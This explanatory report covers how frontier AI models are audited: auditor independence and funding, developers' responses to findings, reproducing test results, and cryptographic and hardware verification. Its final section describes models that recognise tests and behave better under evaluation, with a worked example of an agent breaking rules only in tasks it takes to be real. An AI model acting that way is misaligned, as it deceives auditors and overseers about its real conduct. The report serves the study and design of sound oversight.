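- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise it lacks. A biologist might write the requests about dangerous pathogens.

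Supplementation isn't an independent check of the developer's work.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating a test often reveals coding mistakes, biased scoring or surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. It suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, which is a sensible use of scarce assessors. It also says exact repetition may be impossible because the work is expensive, some test equipment is too sensitive to share, and models don't always give the same answer twice.

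The two proposals differ most on who is in control. In the forum's version, the developer decides when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and gives them the minimum information necessary. The developer's own staff could do some of the robustness testing if they were independent enough of the original testers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for safety claims.

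Brundage and colleagues argue that commercial pressure can overcome the independence of a developer's internal assessors, though developers can fairly say that their own staff know the systems best. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two crashes of which killed 346 people. US regulators had allowed Boeing to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39% of the employees who represented the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management.

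On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, partly to verify any agreed slowdown in AI development. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive material, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

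Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But auditors who share an office with the staff and join them for Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise them. Rotating the auditors would reduce that risk, but it would repeatedly remove people who had learned how the company works. In their open letter later that month, the evaluators asked for several evaluating organisations at each company, which would also help reduce the risk.

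### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

An outside evaluation improves safety only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public evidence that developers act on such evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

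| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and public company response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

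A response counted only if the developer documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or model change, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of serious findings counted as having no response may include faults that developers fixed quietly or while crediting their own staff. If developers had quietly fixed half of these 154, the true response rate would be 57%. The study also omits tests that evaluators never published, and Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found problems before release that developers then corrected. However, a documented response isn't necessarily effective.

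The study shows how little outsiders can verify. If a university reported that the safeguard missed a tenth of harmful requests written in Welsh, the public usually couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the fault. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures, like those in aviation or food safety, for responding to findings and checking the remedies. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also worked on the auditing proposal.

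### Few auditors and little time

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had about 21–50 staff and Apollo Research 15–20. If ten developers each needed a permanent AAL-3 team of 30, they would need 300 people in total, perhaps the entire field. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would worsen the shortage.

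Developers still do most of the published testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly.

Evaluators also have to work quickly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks and sometimes only days, and that findings may be out of date within days or weeks of an audit. They propose matching the checks to the pace of change, with auditors reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, examining each major release, and using software to watch for changes to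 the product.

The supply of auditors could grow if large accounting firms worked with small specialist ones and university researchers trained as part-time auditors. Product testing suggests that enough demand eventually produces competent laboratories, although that industry had decades to develop. Governments could do more of the auditing themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most can hire the experts or keep up with the technology. The UK is a partial exception, since AISI has more than 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo Research combined.

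### The comparison with financial audit

External financial auditors routinely examine companies' most confidential records and publish conclusions that investors rely on, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason to refuse an AI audit. Financial audit is a less reassuring model for who pays the auditor, what standards apply and who is liable for mistakes.

A company usually pays its own financial auditor, which can discourage the auditor from criticizing it. Enron paid $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting to Arthur Andersen, which could have lost both fees by issuing a critical audit. US law later restricted such consulting, but auditors still depend on their clients for fees. Some rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17%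 from each, more than either threshold.

Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for an AAL-3 audit, but they don't specify who. They want companies, auditors and governments to develop alternatives to developer-funded audits quickly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could distribute money from a levy on developers. But insurers are already trying to exclude some AI risks from their policies, and there is little evidence on how well any of the alternatives works.

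Avoiding developers' money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding comes repeatedly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much AI safety work. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who works with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators aren't independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. The objection about the burden of proof is strongest if a developer may release any model in which an auditor finds nothing wrong, and weaker if the developer must first make a specific safety claim and give the auditor the evidence for it.

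Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules, such as those on when a sale counts as revenue. AI auditors have no equivalent rules for what counts as a harmful request or how many such requests a safeguard must block. An AI audit can also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change its model the day after, whereas financial accounts cover a year that has already ended. Supporters of AI audits reply that accounting standards also grew out of practice, and that auditors can begin by checking whether a developer's specific claims are true.

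Someone would still have to write the standards and inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested the idea, basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US brokers. Developers would have a conflict of interest if they controlled such a body, so Brundage and colleagues want the board of their proposed non-profit to have significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

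**Liability.** An accounting firm that misses a fraud may face lawsuits and penalties, which gives it a reason to be careful. But financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud, and the public tends to expect more of them than auditors promise. AI audits at the two lower levels have the same weakness, because the auditor assumes the company isn't lying.

Most AI evaluators are far smaller than the companies they would audit. A non-profit with 40 employees could not survive a large claim from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report, so it might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm. A court could apply this limited protection only once auditors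 had agreed on what good practice is.

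## What it takes to reproduce an AI test result or verify a claim

An auditor who repeats a developer's test will rarely get exactly the same answers, even with full access to the model. The auditor then has to work out whether the difference comes from chance, a change in the set-up or a mistake in the original test. Some developers won't allow a repeat because it would expose their model or their test questions. Cryptography and secure hardware can support certain claims without that exposure, but they prove only narrow facts.

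### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the screening tool's model gives a score of 74 a 60% probability and a score of 71 a 40% probability, the same CV will get both scores over repeated runs. Evaluators can turn this randomness off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

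A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where in theory its answer should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

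The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

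A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Graphics chips (GPUs) divide up their additions differently for different batch sizes, so one customer's request can change the last digits of another's calculation. This seldom matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Thinking Machines found that a server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers, and that a language model's normal calculations don't depend on the order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work. Many engineers had thought that this unpredictable order caused the differences.

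An auditor's hardware and settings can also affect whether a result is reproduced. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly change a model's responses. The effect was greatest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, so early differences have longer to grow. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hosted models in which supposedly deterministic runs produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores on a task. That figure compares extremes, so a typical gap between runs would be much smaller.

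A result may also fail to reproduce because the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. A provider can replace or compress a model, or rewrite its standing instructions, without changing the name that customers use, so a test in March and a repeat in June may concern different models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study could no longer be queried on 17 August 2026.

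The software around the model, called the scaffold, also affects the result. It includes the tools the model can use, the number of retries and, in the screening tool, the program that extracts text from a CV. If the auditor's copy of that program drops the second page of some CVs, the scores will change even though the model is the same. A test written in AISI's Inspect software avoids part of this problem because the auditor can run the same code.

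Many tests also use a second language model to grade the answers. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the developer's grader marks every answer properly. If the auditor's grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in 30, the auditor will report 87% for the same model. Models can be inconsistent at this kind of work. In the same study of reproducibility, they had to list the parts of a prompt whose structure was already marked, with instructions to copy that structure. The overlap between repeated answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

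People can mark a sample of the answers to estimate how often an AI grader is wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit while accounting for the AI grader's errors.

### What identical outputs cost

Thinking Machines removed the variation by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then the same, but the fix made generating answers slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software.

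Later studies measured larger losses. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues found that the slower method could cut a server's output by up to 74%.

Both teams developed faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server answer at full speed, then recalculate the tokens in blocks of fixed size and redo any that don't match, so most of the extra computation goes to requests that need repeatable answers. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then fill every batch up to the same size with dummy entries. Their system produced 15–324% more output than the slower method, but it wastes computation on dummy entries when few requests are running,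 so it suits an evaluator who sends hundreds of questions at once better than a vendor whose traffic varies. Zhao and colleagues supported the method with a mathematical argument and a fairly small test of 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer.

A setting labelled "deterministic" may not give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (*Vosti*, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with one Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every type of test with a Gemma model. They compared the raw numbers from which the software picks a token, so many of these mismatches would not have changed the answer. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

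These guarantees apply only to one combination of hardware and software. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude other chips, software versions and number formats, so an auditor who wants identical outputs has to use the same hardware and software setup as the developer, as well as the same test.

That effort makes most sense when someone wants to trace a single decision. If an investigator reruns the rejected applicant's CV and gets 41 again, with every token identical, the employer's records of the input, version and settings are probably complete. A developer's average score over hundreds of questions doesn't need to be reproduced this exactly. Identical outputs can even hide uncertainty from an auditor, because a tool that always gives a CV 74 looks certain even if 71 was almost as probable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises evaluators not to change the temperature just to reduce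 variation in their results.

### Deciding whether two results agree

Most auditors will look for statistical consistency, meaning that two results differ by no more than chance would explain. For example, a developer might report 90% accuracy on 500 questions, and an auditor might get 87% on 500 fresh questions of the same kind. If the model's true accuracy were 90% in both tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The gap would then be within 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.7 points, in 95% of such comparisons. The 3-point gap is inside that range, so the auditor hasn't shown that the developer's figure is wrong.

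The auditor hasn't confirmed it either. The two observed scores give a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points for the developer's advantage. If the two sides had agreed beforehand to accept a real difference of up to 3 points, this test would be too small to show whether the difference was within that limit. Each side would need about 1,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap.

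**Using the same questions** in both runs changes the calculation, because both runs include the same hard ones. The auditor can ignore the questions on which the runs agree and count only those on which they differ. The table shows two ways the score could fall from 450 correct answers to 435.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the developer, wrong for the auditor | 20 | 40 |
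| Wrong for the developer, right for the auditor | 5 | 25 |
| Net difference | 15 questions (3 points) | 15 questions (3 points) |
| Standard error if only chance is at work | √25/500, or 1.0 point | √65/500, or 1.6 points |
| 95% range | About 2.0 points either way | About 3.2 points either way |
| Is chance a likely explanation? | No | Yes |

In the left-hand column, the results probably differ for some reason other than chance, such as a change of grader or the withdrawal of a tool. The developer's results for each question would help the auditor find the reason. If both set-ups were fully deterministic, even one disagreement would show that they differed.

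Repeating a test with the same questions doesn't show how the model does on others. If the developer's questions had leaked into the model's training data, an auditor who reused them would get the same score. NIST's AI 800-3, as ExecutiveGov describes it, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on a fixed set of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (an estimate for the wider population of similar questions). Auditors should reuse the developer's questions if they suspect the test was faulty, and write new ones if they suspect the score won't hold up in practice.

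Related questions also make a test result less precise. If the developer's 500 questions were 100 questions in five wordings each, and the model got all five right or all five wrong each time, the test would contain only as much information as 100 questions. With two tests of this kind, the standard error in the example would rise from 1.9 points to 4.2, and the 95% range from 3.7 to 8.3. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for such calculations, says that standard errors that allow for related questions can be more than three times the usual size.

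Running each question several times reduces the error that comes from variation in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where averaging repeated answers cut by half or more the uncertainty in comparing two models on the same problems. Repetition doesn't correct for unrepresentative questions.

### What a reproducible report must contain

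A second party can repeat only what the first party wrote down. The table lists the minimum to write down and the kind of problem each omission causes.

| Record | What it should include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version identifier, the company that served it and the date | The second party tests a later model with the same name |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning mode, and limits on time and length | The second party gives the model less time to think and gets a lower score |
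| Prompts | The full text, including standing instructions and worked examples | A change of wording looks like a change in the model |
| Scaffold | Tools, number of retries and the version of the code | A fault in the CV reader looks like a fault in the model |
| Questions | All of them, or a sealed copy if they are secret, with any exclusions | Nobody can compare results question by question |
| Grader | The marking rules, the grading model and its instructions, and its error rate | A stricter grader makes the model look worse |
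| Runs | How many per question, how the evaluator combined them, and the uncertainty | A reader mistakes the best of five attempts for a typical one |

The last omission can make a large difference. A model that solves a hacking task on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). Both figures are correct, but an attacker with plenty of time would care about the second.

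Several checklists set out what to report about a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state in their model reports how they prompted the model, which tools and scaffold they gave it, and what resource limits they set. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a log of each run, any changes the evaluator made during testing, and the criteria for retesting. Developers can report much of this without revealing dangerous test questions, since details such as the number of retries would not help someone make a weapon.

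Published evaluations often leave out basic information. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found that most papers since 2024 omit the reasoning mode, meaning whether and how much the model reasoned before answering. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because the researchers had turned off reasoning that would have helped. The audit offers a 13-item checklist and proposes that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items: the exact model version, the reasoning mode, and conclusions that fit the class of model tested.

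Researchers have been writing about problems in the reporting of evaluations for years. *EvalCards* (2025) reviewed 68 papers from 2018 to 2025 that identified such problems, examined their consequences or proposed better practices. Evaluations also often understate their statistical error. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. A reported standard error of 1 point would then actually be between 1.7 and 2.5 points, and many differences that looked real could be due to chance.

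Good records let people find mistakes even when nobody can run the model again. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* re-examined seven claims and assumptions from its authors' own work, and only one remained strongly supported. Existing data was enough to reveal every failure. An auditor could check claims about a withdrawn model in the same way if the developer had kept the model's individual answers as well as its average scores.

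### Hashes that fix a model or a dataset in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one digit gives a different one, and there is no practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The screening tool's vendor could publish the hashes of its model and its test CVs before running a test. An auditor who later received the files would recalculate the hashes. If they matched the published ones, the vendor hadn't replaced the model or removed unfavourable CVs after seeing the results.

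If the hidden data are easy to guess, the vendor has to add a long random number before calculating the hash. Otherwise an outsider could hash every likely value, such as "yes" and "no", and see which one matched.

An ordinary hash takes very little computation, even for a large model. A commitment that supports later mathematical proofs about the model takes longer to prepare. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a way to prove how a developer trained a model, reports preparation times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model it covers, which has 13 billion parameters.

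A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the vendor chose earlier, not that the vendor used it for its customers. The vendor could also publish hashes of ten different test sets and later reveal only the one on which the tool did best. The auditor therefore needs to know how many hashes the vendor published, and should ask about any whose files it never revealed.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed part of their memory that the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read. They can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of what they ran. An audit with such a chip would go roughly as follows:

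1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program and record its hash.
2. The chip loads the program into the sealed area and calculates the hash of what it loaded.
3. The developer sends its model and the auditor sends the test questions, both in encrypted form. Only the agreed program can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score. The chip signs the score and the hashes with a key that comes from its manufacturer.
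5. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with those the two sides recorded.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this method for safety benchmarks. The auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer, who could otherwise train its next model on them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which draws on a report written with Pattern Labs, describes a related use, in which customers' data can be read only on servers that can be verified as trustworthy.

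The chip does the normal calculation and adds encryption and a signature, so this method should take much less computation than mathematically proving every step. It can also handle large models, since Nvidia's H100, a chip many companies use for AI, has a confidential computing mode.

The result is only as trustworthy as the hardware. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that its method depends on the manufacturers, and researchers have published practical attacks on this kind of chip, including BadRAM, which targets its memory. The risk is greater when a developer hosts the audit on its own machines, because it has physical access and a motive to interfere. An attestation also can't show that the agreed program tests the model properly. If a faulty network setting stops the model from starting 80 of 200 hacking tasks, the chip will still sign the misleading score.

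### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that they did a calculation correctly without revealing secret numbers used in it, such as a language model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using these proofs for evaluations. A developer would prove that its model produced each answer to a test, then combine the proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness. Anyone checking the certificate would not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

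Such proofs were too slow for large models until recently. The only earlier proof for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a free prototype that does the same work in about nine seconds.

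A provider that uses FlashProve first publishes a commitment to its weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick and that the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider attaches a proof to each reply, and the customer checks it against the commitment on an ordinary computer.

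In the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a rival system for models whose weights are already public. The table compares the two systems with an earlier one, zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's speed.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
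| Time to make a proof | 388 seconds for one use of the model | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 requests | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 0.18 MB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model normally | Not measured | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

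At these speeds, an auditor could get proofs for a whole test. For 500 multiple-choice questions, each needing a 1,024-token request, FlashProve would take about 80 minutes on one H100. The proofs would fill 9.4 GB, and checking them one after another would take about 2.4 hours. But a company would need dozens of times as many chips to prove every reply to every customer.

Multiple-choice questions also suit FlashProve because, as Solberg points out, each proof checks only a single token by default, which is enough for the letter A, B, C or D but not for an essay. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof will verify the shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and how the software sampled each token. But each of its proofs reveals a little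 about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a private model's weights.

Both systems also run their proofs on a slightly different model from the one the developer trained. They replace its rounded decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, so that every step has one right answer. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked a different next token from the original in 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's did so in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Many of these differences may be harmless, and Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. Still, test results for the original may not hold for the whole-number version, so the auditor should test the version that customers will get.

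Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, and people still have to inspect the program that makes the proofs.

Faster methods provide less certainty. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI* records all the model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and lets the customer check the neurons along one path through the network in about 12 milliseconds. This check could catch a provider that substituted a cheaper model, but it might miss a small change elsewhere in the network. The proof also has to include some of the model's weights.

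Proving how a developer trained a model is harder than proving that the model produced a particular reply. *zkLLMPoT* takes up to 131 seconds to prove the part of training it covers for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, but developers train large models on trillions of tokens. A developer therefore can't yet use these proofs to show that it kept test questions out of its training data.

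### Secure rooms for auditors

The oldest method is for the auditor to visit the developer. The developer sets up a room with a computer that has no outside connection and loads the model, documents and test records onto it. The auditor brings the test questions, runs them, reads the records and asks the staff about anything unclear. Before the auditor leaves, the developer checks the auditor's notes for secrets, under rules both sides agreed in advance.

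A person on site can find things that no proof covers, such as a test that the developer ran but never reported. The method also works for a model of any size. Most of the cost is for people's time, and Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an audit is $300,000.

Everyone outside the room has to trust the auditor, though. If the developer stops the auditor from copying the test logs, as Illinois law allows, a second auditor has to start again. The developer could also load a safer model than the one it sells. To guard against this, the auditor can calculate and publish the hash of the model in the room. A customer who later receives a reply with a proof can then check that it came from the same model. Constantin lists this among the uses Anthropic sees for FlashProve, since evaluators can't currently confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets.

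### A proven answer can still be wrong

None of these methods shows that a model's judgment is right. As projectvail notes, models sometimes invent sources or misrepresent real ones, and a proof would confirm only that the model wrote the false citation. Qin and colleagues make the same point about deterministic software, which can give the same wrong answer every time.

In the case of the rejected applicant, the vendor might prove that version 3.1 of its language model produced the score of 41 from a certain text. The proof starts with the text the model received, so it would still be valid if the CV reader had confused the dates of two jobs and created a five-year gap. Someone would have to compare that text with her CV to find the error. Even if the text was right, only a person who understood the job could judge whether 41 was a fair score.

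Proofs are most useful for ruling out explanations for a result. If the employer can show which model, text and settings produced the score, the applicant and the vendor can argue about the judgment rather than about what the software did.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, and repeating the test won't reveal this. For example, an AI agent might break its rules in 5% of tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's tasks as tests, the auditor will measure a rate of about 1%. With 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.8% to 1.2%. A second laboratory using the same tasks would get much the same result, and both results would be far below the 5% rate for tasks the agent takes to be real.

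Tests often contain clues that they are tests. An auditor of the screening tool might take 1,000 CVs and make two copies of each that differ only in the applicant's first name. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the name, but real applications don't arrive in matching pairs with the same layout. A model that detected the pattern could score the pairs equally and still treat real applicants differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to cheat, but a model could learn during training to respond more carefully to text that looks like a test.

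Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using real CVs, with the owners' permission, and submitting them through the same website as an employer would. They can also compare test results with the tool's pass rates in actual use, although nobody knows for certain which real applicants deserved to pass. Testing for a behaviour in real use also becomes less safe the more dangerous the behaviour is.

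Transluce's experiment with newer models suggests that a model's written reasoning may not show that the model suspects it is being tested. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity can look for signs of that suspicion there, but finding none wouldn't prove that the model mistook the test for real use.

Cryptographic proofs also can't detect a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. FlashProve could show that the model tested and the model sold have the same weights, which would rule out a special version for auditors. But this kind of model uses the same weights in both settings, so every proof would be valid.
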